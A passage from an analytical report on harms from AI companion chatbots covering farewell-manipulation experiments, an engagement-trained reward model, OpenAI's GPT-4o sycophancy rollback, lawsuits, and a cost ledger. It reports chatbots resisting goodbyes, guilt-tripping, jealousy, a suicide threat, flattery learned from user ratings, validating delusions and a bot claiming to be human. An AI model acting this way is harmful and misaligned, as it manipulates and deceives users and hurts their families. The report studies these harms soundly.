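De Freitas and colleagues tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, the character from their loneliness experiments, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative reply of a kind found in the audit. People could then leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. Those who got a neutral farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and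 sent 3.6 messages. Even the least effective tactic, a plea not to be abandoned, kept people for 42 seconds.

Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who received the "one more thing" message were more curious than those who received a neutral farewell, but did not expect to enjoy continuing more than the others did. Staying an extra minute and a half is far less than dependence, and these were paid participants who had only just started talking to Jessie. But the experiments show that a reply can keep people in a conversation after they have said they want to leave.

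The audit cannot show who chose the replies. De Freitas and colleagues write that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, which implies a decision, but they also list as an open question whether designers know how common the tactics are. The replies have several possible origins, and each would receive a different grade:

- If an employee wrote an instruction telling characters to delay departures, the company used the delay as a means to keep people on the app.
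- If training rewarded long conversations and the tactic emerged from that, the company aimed at long conversations, and the tactic was probably foreseeable but not looked for.
- If a user wrote a clingy character, the user may have intended the clinginess, and the company's part was to host it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some of what they found may have come from the characters' authors. This explanation doesn't work for Replika, where they tested the company's own companion.

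Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave. De Freitas and colleagues take this as a sign that design intent matters. They may well be right, since Flourish is a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. But Flourish is a single company that differs from the others in many ways, so it is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

A company that waited for complaints would probably miss the most effective tactic, "one more thing". In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply and 74 after the character grabbed the user's arm, but only 43 after "one more thing". This helps explain how a company could keep using the tactic without noticing. The five companies have had less of an excuse for not noticing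 since August 2025, when the audit came out and named them.

Experiments with strangers show little about what happens inside a long relationship. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between about 18 and 25 years old, 13 of whom also shared chat excerpts. Several described companions that asked for reassurance, escalated the relationship or started quarrels. From these accounts, Chen and Hiniker define "relationship-based deceptive patterns" as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships, so that users act in ways that benefit the product rather than themselves.

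This definition is useful because it identifies what the pattern exploits. A companion that claims to be hurt exploits a user's kindness, whereas older deceptive designs, such as a hidden cancel button, exploit haste or inattention. Being more alert therefore does little to protect the user from the companion. But the definition could describe either a purpose or an effect, and Chen and Hiniker have evidence only of effects. They say that companies designed companions to hold on to users, but they had no prompts, training records or staff interviews from any company.

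Two cases involving AI companions would probably receive different grades. One woman's companion would "block" her after an argument, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back and then had to pay for more. The company certainly intended the message limit to earn money. It is unknown whether anyone intended the quarrels to use up the messages, but sales figures from the hours after quarrels would at least show whether the company profited from them. In the other case, a Character.AI character threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. A user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a novel, so the threat may have come from the persona. Character.AI could still have foreseen that characters of this kind would make such threats.

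In the third case, a man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, and it responded with a message about whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a partner, and the man may have encouraged this manner himself, so the remark is weak evidence that OpenAI planned to keep him using it. The sample of 16 is too small to show how common such cases are, and participants chose which excerpts to share.

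### Training on engagement

Chai, one of the companies in the audit, had already published an unusually frank account of its aims. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues tried to make chatbots that people would talk to for longer and return to. The work is several years old and used a small model by current standards, but it shows clearly how an engagement target shapes a chatbot's behaviour.

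They needed millions of examples of engaging replies and did not want to pay people to label them, so they used signs that users leave anyway. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. They trained a reward model to estimate

$$R(r) = P(\text{the user writes back} \mid r, \text{the conversation so far}),$$

where $r$ is a possible reply. The chatbot then generated several candidates, four in the early tests, and sent the one with the highest score. Chai compared this system with the plain chatbot on randomly chosen users. The best version made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of users who were still coming back later, by more than 30%.

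Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating. This assumption is reasonable for most of a conversation but fails at the end. Their labelling rule counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure because nobody answered it, and a graceful goodbye is nearly always the last reply. A reply that provokes "wait, what did you want to say?" or an irritated "I said I'm leaving" counts as a success. A reward model trained on these labels could therefore learn to score replies higher when they resist a goodbye, even if no employee had thought of the tactic. Chai also tried labels based on star ratings and on requests for a different reply, which would not penalise a goodbye in the same way.

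It is doubtful that this happened at Chai. In the 2025 audit, its characters resisted 13.5% of goodbyes, the lowest rate among the five apps whose characters resisted any. The company may have changed its training by then, or the effect may have been weak. Still, the mechanism is a reason to check any system that learns from whether users write back, as Meta's partly does.

Chai fairly clearly intended longer conversations and repeat visits, since it stated those aims in print. If its training also made its chatbots clingy, that effect was fairly clearly foreseeable, because anyone who asked how the training rule treated a conversation's last message could have predicted it.

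### How dependence can be a means when nobody wants the harm

Companies rarely want their users to suffer, but dependence can still be part of their business model. A companion company earns money when people return, and many return because they have formed a bond. Replika openly encourages that bond by advertising a companion who cares, so attachment is an intended outcome and a means to revenue. If the bond becomes emotional dependence, it still brings the user back.

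Two subscribers may open the app every night, one because she enjoys it and the other out of compulsion, having tried three times to stop. A retention dashboard would count them equally. If the company's staff never looked into why people returned, they failed to look for the second subscriber's dependence. If they knew that some of their retention came from people who wanted to leave, and relied on them in their plans, they used dependence as a means, however much they regretted it.

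The company could object that it was relying on her visits, not her dependence, and would have been just as pleased if she had come back for fun. The objection has some force, because the plan did not require her to be unhappy. But it can be tested if the company offers a feature that helps people cut down when they ask to. If the company finds that the feature works and withdraws it because those people visit less, it can no longer say that it did not need visits they were trying to avoid.

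How a company charges also affects its incentive to prolong conversations. An app that shows advertisements or sells extra messages earns more from each additional hour. An app with a flat monthly fee needs renewals, and very long sessions mostly add to its computing costs. This incentive does not show what any particular company did. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising at the time of the audit, but among them they had the two highest rates of resisted goodbyes and the lowest of the five.

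Distress during an outage is different, because it earns the company nothing and may drive users away. In the case of the woman who lay awake, an operator might have used her reliance as a means but sincerely wished her bad night had never happened. The investigator should therefore grade the reliance and the bad night separately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Outsiders seldom learn what a company knew before a release. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is an exception, because the company published two accounts of what went wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode explains that sycophantic models may exploit quirks in their human evaluators, which makes their answers look better without improving them.

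The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described "unintended side effects" of trying to be useful and supportive. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and was more detailed:

1. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check.
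2. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no test for it among its checks before release. It had research under way on emotional reliance, which was not part of those checks either.
3. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it.
4. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.
5. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as the wrong call.
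6. The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly and changed its standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI aimed for users' approval, among other goals, but not for flattery, which its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discourage. Training favoured flattering replies because people rewarded them, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have chosen flattery as a means of winning better ratings.

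The choice is therefore between "foreseen and accepted" and "foreseeable but not looked for", and on OpenAI's account the second fits better. Managers heard the testers' doubts and went ahead, which suggests acceptance, but the testers had not identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. A milder grade is hard to defend, because OpenAI's own staff knew of the risk and the company could have added a test before the release, as it later promised to do. De Freitas and colleagues also cite two research papers from 2023 on flattery that arises when developers train models on people's preferences.

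The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI was not willing to accept the flattery once it saw it, although a company worried only about its reputation might have acted just as fast. OpenAI also wrote the account and chose what to include, so the parts that reflect badly on it, such as the admission that it overruled its testers, are the easiest to believe.

The same flattery in a later release would deserve a harsher grade, because OpenAI and other developers who train on users' ratings have now been warned. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in February 2026, it knew from the protests over the 2025 change to GPT-5 that some people would grieve, and it accepted that distress. This does not make the decision wrong, since a company can have good reasons to withdraw a model and cannot keep every old one running forever. But because OpenAI foresaw the distress, it is fair to ask what it did to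 soften the loss.

### What outsiders can judge

A sceptic might reply that the GPT-4o case proves very little, because most companies never publish such an account. Within a company, the engineer who chose a reward signal, the manager who approved the release and the founder who promised investors growth may all have wanted different things, and their messages are private. Training can also produce behaviour that none of them chose.

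This objection is largely right for the top of the table. Without documents or testimony, an investigator can seldom show that a company used dependence as a means, and should not infer it just because the company made money. Published research such as Chai's is an exception, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents.

An outsider can often work out whether a harm was foreseeable, because that depends on what a careful company would have known. The investigator can ask what researchers had published by the date of the decision, what had already gone wrong at similar companies and what a simple test would have found. The farewell audit needed only 200 short conversations per app and two readers. Any of the companies could have run it on its own product in a few days, so none can plausibly call the result unforeseeable.

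After a harm has occurred, earlier warnings look obvious, and people forget the many warnings that came to nothing. This makes it too easy to conclude that the harm was foreseen. The investigator should therefore use only evidence from before the decision and ask whether it pointed to this kind of harm. A report that users of a similar app lost sleep when it failed is stronger evidence of foresight than a general worry that people will take chatbots too seriously.

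Such a report exists for outages. Since the UK AI Security Institute published its findings about Character.AI's forum, any companion operator could foresee that an outage would distress some attached users. If the woman's outage came after that, her bad night was at least foreseeable. If the operator had discussed that risk and decided not to pay for backup servers, it accepted the harm.

Some incident records allow only a yes or no answer to whether a harm was intended. The CSET taxonomy, from a research centre at Georgetown University, counts unclear cases as unintentional. This protects companies from unproven accusations, but it puts harms that followed an ignored warning in the same category as harms no one foresaw. An investigator using such a record should also note whether the harm was intended, foreseen or unforeseen, and give the evidence.

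### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Courts have long judged what companies should have known. The best-known case about an AI companion began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her allegations, which it had to treat as true at that stage of the case.

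Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months, wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one character, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. She claimed that the defendants had sold a defective product, acted negligently, caused a wrongful death, intentionally inflicted emotional distress, enriched themselves unjustly and broken Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices.

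Of these claims, intentional infliction of emotional distress generally requires proof that the defendant acted deliberately or recklessly, while negligence requires only that a careful defendant would have foreseen a risk. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports Garcia's argument that the defendants either knew their chatbot would harm a child or would have known if they had taken reasonable care. That argument covers both "foreseen and accepted" and "foreseeable but not looked for", so she could win on negligence without proving what anyone at the company had thought.

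As part of her evidence of foresight, she alleged that in 2021, before Character.AI existed, its founders were working at Google and wanted to release a chatbot called LaMDA, but Google refused on grounds of safety and fairness. Google employees had raised the concern that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. If true, this shows that the founders knew of a general risk, but not that they expected a child to die. A jury would have had to decide whether such a broad warning was enough.

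The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, barred all the claims, and that the app was not legally a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Character.AI said publicly that it cared deeply about users' safety and aimed to provide an "engaging and safe" space, according to a report on Middle Tennessee State University's website.

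In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. According to the legal blog AI Laws, she noted in her discussion of negligence that a duty of care arises when conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm to others. MTSU's report adds that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", though she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive it.

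The judge dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The dismissal was not a finding that the harm was unintended. The news site Futurism points out that such a claim is difficult to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died, whatever the company intended.

None of these rulings decided whether the company had foreseen anything. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early victories might give claimants false hope about how such cases will end. In January 2026, before the case was decided, the defendants agreed "in principle" to settle it and others, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen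 mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered the company, its founders and Google, and that they also settled four other cases. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so a settlement is not an admission, and an investigator should record Garcia's account as alleged, with no finding either way. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, which may make a fuller answer less likely.

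### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety* (2026) adds that the states allege ChatGPT fostered dangerous emotional dependence and OpenAI misled parents.

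The states allege different degrees of intent for ChatGPT's agreeableness and for the harms. If OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win trust, it used agreeableness as a means. On the harms, AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that prosecutors described a "reckless pursuit of profit". Calling someone reckless roughly means that they saw a serious risk and went ahead.

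OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system could be perfect. It pointed to parental controls and reminders to take a break. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) also reports that the company promised to keep adding safeguards. Such safeguards are evidence that OpenAI does not want children to come to harm, but also that it foresaw that some might. The remaining dispute is about whether it did enough and how early it acted.

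Either side could use OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update. The states could cite that OpenAI trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and overruled its testers. OpenAI could answer that its rules discouraged flattery and that it withdrew the update within days. But the update was only one release, and the suits cover far more than flattery.

The states may not need to prove intent, because they are suing under consumer protection laws. Many of these laws prohibit misleading claims or practices without requiring proof that the company meant to mislead, although deliberate deception can increase the penalty. The states want both financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Whether the company intended or foresaw the harm matters mostly for the penalties, since a safeguard is useful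 either way.

Classifying a harm as intended can also make it harder for the person harmed to collect compensation from the defendant's insurer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, Henson explains that ordinary business policies often exclude intentional misconduct and do not typically cover mental and emotional harm. If a family proved that a company had deliberately made its users dependent, the insurer might therefore not have to pay. Henson adds that claimants often frame their cases to fit the defendant's insurance. So a complaint that alleges only negligence is no sign that the lawyers lacked evidence of intent.

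## Finding who bears the cost

After grading the intent behind a harm, an investigator has to work out who bears its cost. A user's lost night of sleep and her sister's may be equally unpleasant, but they call for different remedies, because only the user chose to have the app. The test for an externality separates the two:

1. List everyone whose life the chatbot changed, for better or worse.
2. Strike out the provider, including its staff and investors.
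3. Strike out the user.
4. Whatever happened to the people still on the list is an externality.

In the outage example, the list contains the woman, the operator, the sister she rang at one in the morning and the colleagues who covered for her the next day. Striking out the woman and the operator leaves the sister and the colleagues. The woman's own bad night is not an externality, and it would not be one even if she were severely dependent on the character.

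Companies have some reason to care about harm to customers, who can leave, complain or refuse to pay. This makes a dependent user's suffering different from harm to outsiders, though people often call it an externality because the company doesn't pay for it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate the difference with a recall of Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Drivers who hear about bad brakes can buy another car, but pedestrians have no purchase to withhold. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield therefore expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers.

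### Costs that users impose on themselves

Economists call a user's suffering an internality if she didn't properly account for it when she chose to open the app. The best measurements of internalities come from studies of social media.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) defines addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more later. A self-control problem means that a person plans to cut down and then doesn't. A habit alone may do no harm, but a self-control problem makes people use more than they planned, and through habit formation that extra use makes them want more later.

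Their experiment, run in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, measured each part separately. To test for habit, they paid some people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, so cutting back had made it easier to keep use down.

A test for self-control problems let another group of people set daily limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% used them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they expected to follow their own plans without it.

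Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. They put the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can overuse a product and still be better off with it.

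The 31% figure comes from volunteers' use of social media in 2020, so it would be a poor estimate for companion apps, but the same method would work for them. Suppose the woman in the example is asked on a Sunday how long she wants her chats to be in the coming week. If she would limit them to half an hour, the time beyond that is probably an internality. If she would choose the same long evenings again, she may simply enjoy the chats. Allcott and colleagues propose a similar test for telling addictive features from merely engaging ones, since both increase the time people spend.

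Her distress during the outage is harder to classify. If she had considered the risk of an outage and decided the evenings were worth it, she accepted the distress as a possible result. More likely, she never considered that risk while the habit was forming, which makes the distress an internality.

With an externality, the harm falls on people other than those making the choice, so a tax, a rule or a lawsuit has to give the choosers a reason to change. An internality harms the person making the choice, and she may already want to choose differently. A limit she sets herself can help her without restricting other users. This matters because self-control problems vary widely. In the social media experiment, they added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Governments tax some goods, such as cigarettes, partly to curb overuse, but a tax on chatbot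 use would also fall on people who have no trouble stopping.

### Children, misled users and bereaved families

A child who uses an AI companion is still the user, so the child's own distress is not an externality. Calling it an internality is also awkward, because that term assumes a person has settled long-term wishes and fails to act on them. Allcott and colleagues point out that adolescents may not yet have settled wishes about how much use is good for them, and therefore expect young people to show little demand for limits on themselves. Where a parent chose or allowed the app, the parent made the decision and the child suffers the distress, which looks more like an externality within the family. The clearest entry is "cost to the user, a minor", with a note of who made the choice. Whoever picks the remedy can then see that self-set limits are unlikely to be enough.

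A misled user lacks the facts about a system, whereas someone with an internality neglects a harm to herself that she could have considered. Askell and colleagues treat the misled user's problem as a failure of information, because buyers who can't judge how risky a system is can't adjust what they are willing to pay for it. If the user would have chosen differently had somebody told her the truth, the remedy starts with the company's honesty, since a tool for self-control wouldn't give her the missing facts.

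A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" told Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old, that it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York. He fell on the way there and died of his injuries, according to OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. The user was the one harmed, but calling the harm an internality would blame him for overlooking something the chatbot had deceived him about.

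His wife and children neither made nor used the chatbot, so their grief counts as an externality. The OECD entry lists only "Consumers" as affected, so anyone using that field to count harms to third parties would miss the family. Relatives can sometimes win compensation in court for part of their loss, as Megan Garcia tried to do after her son's death. A successful claim makes the company pay, and the prospect of one may make it more careful. But the harm is still an externality because it fell on people outside the transaction. The investigator should record the death and the family's loss separately, since compensation for one does not make up for the other.

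### Partners, relatives, friends and emergency services

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, W. Bradley Knox and colleagues sort harms by whether they affect the user, the user's relationships with other people, or society. They link each harm to a trait of the companion and to the harm's possible effects. They describe most of these links as hypotheses, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

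| Level | Proposed pathway | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User | A product closes and its users grieve | Documented several times |
| User | The relationship has no natural end, so leaving feels like abandonment | Users' own accounts |
| Relationships | A jealous or needy companion draws the user away from other people | Jealous replies documented; their effect on relationships alleged in lawsuits |
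| Relationships | A companion that tolerates abuse teaches users to treat people badly | Hypothesis |
| Society | Users' empathy stops anyone from shutting down a dangerous companion | Hypothesis, with a related robot experiment |
| Society | People influence each other less and AI influences them more, so social norms freeze | Hypothesis |

The levels do not correspond exactly to who is harmed. When a friendship fades, both the user and the friend lose a friend, but only the friend's loss is an externality. Knox and colleagues also compare the outcome with two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a better-designed one. A husband might be happier than he was before his wife had a companion, but less happy than if the companion had encouraged her to spend time with him. He has been harmed under the second comparison, but not under this report's definition of an outcome.

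Jealous behaviour is easy to document. Knox and colleagues quote an early Bing chatbot telling a married reporter that he and his spouse did not love each other, and a Replika user whose companion said it preferred that the user not date anyone else. These replies show that the trait exists, but not that a marriage suffered. The robot experiment also leaves the harm untested. People were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it had fearfully objected to being turned off, and many said they felt sorry for it, but nobody had to weigh that pity against a real danger.

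Researchers have studied partners the most. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* reports that 15% of young American adults who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulates a committed partner. The institute also links this use to less stable relationships and poorer communication. According to Deseret News (2026), the survey covered 2,431 people aged 18 to 30, and Brian Willoughby, a fellow of the institute, said it was unclear whether AI companions damage relationships or people in poor relationships turn to them.

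OECD's *AI Chatbot Romances Undermine Real-Life Relationships Among Young Adults* (2026) omits that caution and classifies the same survey as an incident in which companions "directly or indirectly led to harm". The monitor labels the rationale containing this claim as AI-generated. An investigator should record an association and leave the cause open.

Users' accounts differ on whether AI companions harm their partners and friends. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI romance, some people said that companions had disrupted these relationships, yet they hesitated to delete the companions. Interviewees in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) described comparing human partners with an AI that never argued, and some thought it could replace friends more readily than partners. But *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found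 that some human partners accepted the arrangement and thought it did the user good, so the effect on these partners may even be a benefit.

The strongest evidence of effects on friends is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which people saw others more after giving up AI assistants. The French trial's finding of more dinners eaten alone points the same way, because some of those dinners would otherwise have been shared.

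The most severe cases can also affect users' relatives. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 reports, some of them from parents, siblings and partners. Its questionnaire for these relatives lists divorce, loss of child custody and loss of a home as possible consequences, each of which would affect the whole household. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied people who spent weeks deluded, which badly damaged their relationships and careers. Both papers selected cases in which harm had already occurred, so neither can show how common such harm is.

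In one case in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT repeatedly validated a man's belief that people were persecuting him, and he later killed his mother and himself. He had a history of mental instability and alcoholism, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed. If it did contribute, his mother's death was clearly an externality, because she was not the user.

Hospitals, police and crisis lines bear costs too. *Lost in Delusion* includes users admitted to hospital with psychosis or after a suicide attempt, and insurers or taxpayers usually pay for much of that care. The total burden on these services is unknown. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret, because calls to a crisis line could rise if chatbots were making people worse or if they were referring people who needed help.

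### Voting advice, electricity and memory chips

The same test works for chatbots that nobody treats as a friend. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), written for NPR just before the American midterm elections, reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a step. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly used its developer interface, but the researchers said their comparison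 with the website gave similar results (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026).

A user who misses the deadline loses her vote, which harms her. The externality is the effect on everyone else, who get a result that leaves out some people who meant to vote. The result will hardly change if the errors fall evenly across voters, but they may not. Gardner reports that chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The size of the civic harm remains unknown because the study counted answers rather than lost votes, and some misinformed users would have found the same outdated page with a search engine.

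Electricity also has both internal and external costs. The provider pays for the power its data centres use and recovers the money from subscribers or advertisers, so the bill is not an externality. Pollution from the power station is an externality unless a tax or permit makes the generator pay for it. How much of that pollution one user causes depends on the model, the hardware and the source of the power.

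Data centres also need memory chips. When they buy enough to make chips scarce, phones cost more, including for people who have never used a chatbot. By the test, these phone buyers bear an externality. Economists call it a pecuniary externality, meaning one that reaches people through prices, and they usually leave it out when they add up the costs to society.

If the price of the memory in a phone rises from $30 to $40, the buyer loses $10 and the chip maker gains it. The higher price also encourages manufacturers to make more chips and directs scarce chips to the buyers who will pay most. But when soot from a power station damages someone's lungs, no one else receives a matching gain.

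This rests on the first theorem of welfare economics, a standard result that says a competitive market, under certain conditions, leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. One condition is that prices account for everything important, which they fail to do when a factory's soot harms its neighbors. A rise in the price of chips doesn't violate the condition, because it is part of how the price system normally works. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) explains that when prices leave out something important, the theorem's conclusion fails until taxes, liability or regulation correct the omission.

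Ten dollars can matter more to a phone buyer on a low income than to a chip maker's shareholders. A chip maker with few competitors might also hold back production to keep prices high, which would be a real loss. An investigator should therefore list price effects, but in a separate column so that nobody adds them to harms like pollution.

### Benefits to people who never used the chatbot

Externalities can also be good. If a companion helps someone through a bad night, a friend who would have stayed up with them can sleep. If even a few of the students who said that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts were right, their families were spared a loss far larger than most of the harms above. Knox and colleagues cite a study in which people offering peer support wrote more empathetic messages with an AI's help. If those messages comfort the recipients, the recipients benefit without using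 the AI themselves.

Chatbots may also have a civic benefit to weigh against the voting errors. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. If fewer people repeat a false story, those who would have heard it from them also benefit, but the test didn't measure whether the chatbots' answers changed what anyone believed.

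Askell and colleagues argue that companies tend to provide too little of such benefits because the people who gain from them don't pay. If a companion persuades its user to ring her sister at a sensible hour, the sister benefits, but the operator earns nothing and may lose an evening of the user's engagement.

### A proposal to list externalities separately

Some classifications of AI harm make this distinction. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) divides harms into "direct harm domains" and "negative externality domains". Direct harms result from what an AI system writes or does, and include self-harm, fraud and discrimination. Negative externalities are harms that the system's outputs do not directly cause, such as those from using resources like energy, minerals and labour to build and run AI.

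This is a division by cause, and the companion case shows how far it can depart from a division by who pays:

| Harm | Domain in the proposal | Externality by the test above? |
|---|---|---|
| A companion encourages its user to hurt herself, and she does | Direct | No |
| A chatbot validates a man's delusions, and he kills his mother | Direct | Yes |
| The servers fail, and a user lies awake | Negative externality | No |
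| A data centre's power station pollutes the air | Negative externality | Yes |

The chatbot produced no output on the night of the outage, so on a strict reading the harm belongs with energy and mining, which is an odd grouping. The proposal also has no entry for emotional dependence, although its entries for self-harm and manipulation come close.

The division is still useful, since an engineer can retrain a model that writes harmful replies but must deal with a power station by other means, but its second label is confusing. The domains could be called "harm from outputs" and "harm from other causes", and a separate field could record who is harmed. Gipiškis and colleagues would probably not object, since they say that there is no obvious best way to sort a list of risks and that its completeness matters more.

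### A ledger for one subscription

A subscription can be a good deal for the user and the provider but a bad one overall. In the following ledger, where every number is invented, the user pays $20 a month but would have paid up to $30, and serving them costs the provider $12.

| Entry | Who bears or receives it | Dollars a month |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chats to her when she subscribes, less the price | User | +10 |
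| Price, less running costs | Provider | +8 |
| Lost sleep that she left out of account | User, later | −8 |
| Less of her company | Partner and friends | −12 |
| Calls at one in the morning during outages | Sister | −2 |
| Fewer late calls on all the other nights | Sister and friends | +3 |
| Pollution from electricity | The public | −1 |
| Dearer memory chips | Phone buyers | −1 |
| Dearer memory chips | Chip makers | +1 |
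| **Total** | | **−2** |

The first two lines total $18 and are the only amounts included in the company's accounts or the user's decision. Subtracting only the $8 internality leaves $10, and subtracting only the $12 net external cost leaves $6. Subtracting both gives a net loss of $2 from the subscription for society as a whole.

In symbols, let $v$ be what the chats are worth to the user when she chooses, $p$ the price, $c$ the running cost, $I$ the internality and $E$ the net external cost, leaving out the chip prices because they cancel. Then

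$$W = (v - p) + (p - c) - I - E = v - c - I - E,$$

which here is $30 - 12 - 8 - 12 = -2$. The price drops out for the same reason that the dearer chips do: one person pays it and another receives it. A discount would therefore make the user happier without changing the total, unless it led her to chat more.

The user is still $2 ahead after counting her lost sleep, so she could sincerely say that the app is good for her. A bedtime limit that removed the whole internality without reducing her enjoyment would raise the total to +$6, but her partner and friends would still be $12 worse off unless she spent the saved time with them.

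The largest entry is the least certain. Nobody has put a reliable price on an evening that a partner would have liked to share, and if this one were worth $9 a month instead of $12, the total would be +$1. An investigator filling in a real ledger should give a range for each line and check whether the total changes sign within those ranges. If it does, the names in the middle column are more useful than the total, because they show whom to ask next.

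## Recording the harm in a taxonomy

A ledger like this describes a single subscription. To learn how often outages distress people, or whether companion apps do more harm this year than last, investigators have to record many cases the same way. They do this with a harms taxonomy, a fixed set of categories with a definition for each.

Counts of harm are comparable only if they use the same definitions. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, looked at two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. Both showed a steep rise, but their totals differed widely, probably because the two organisations defined harm and gathered reports differently.

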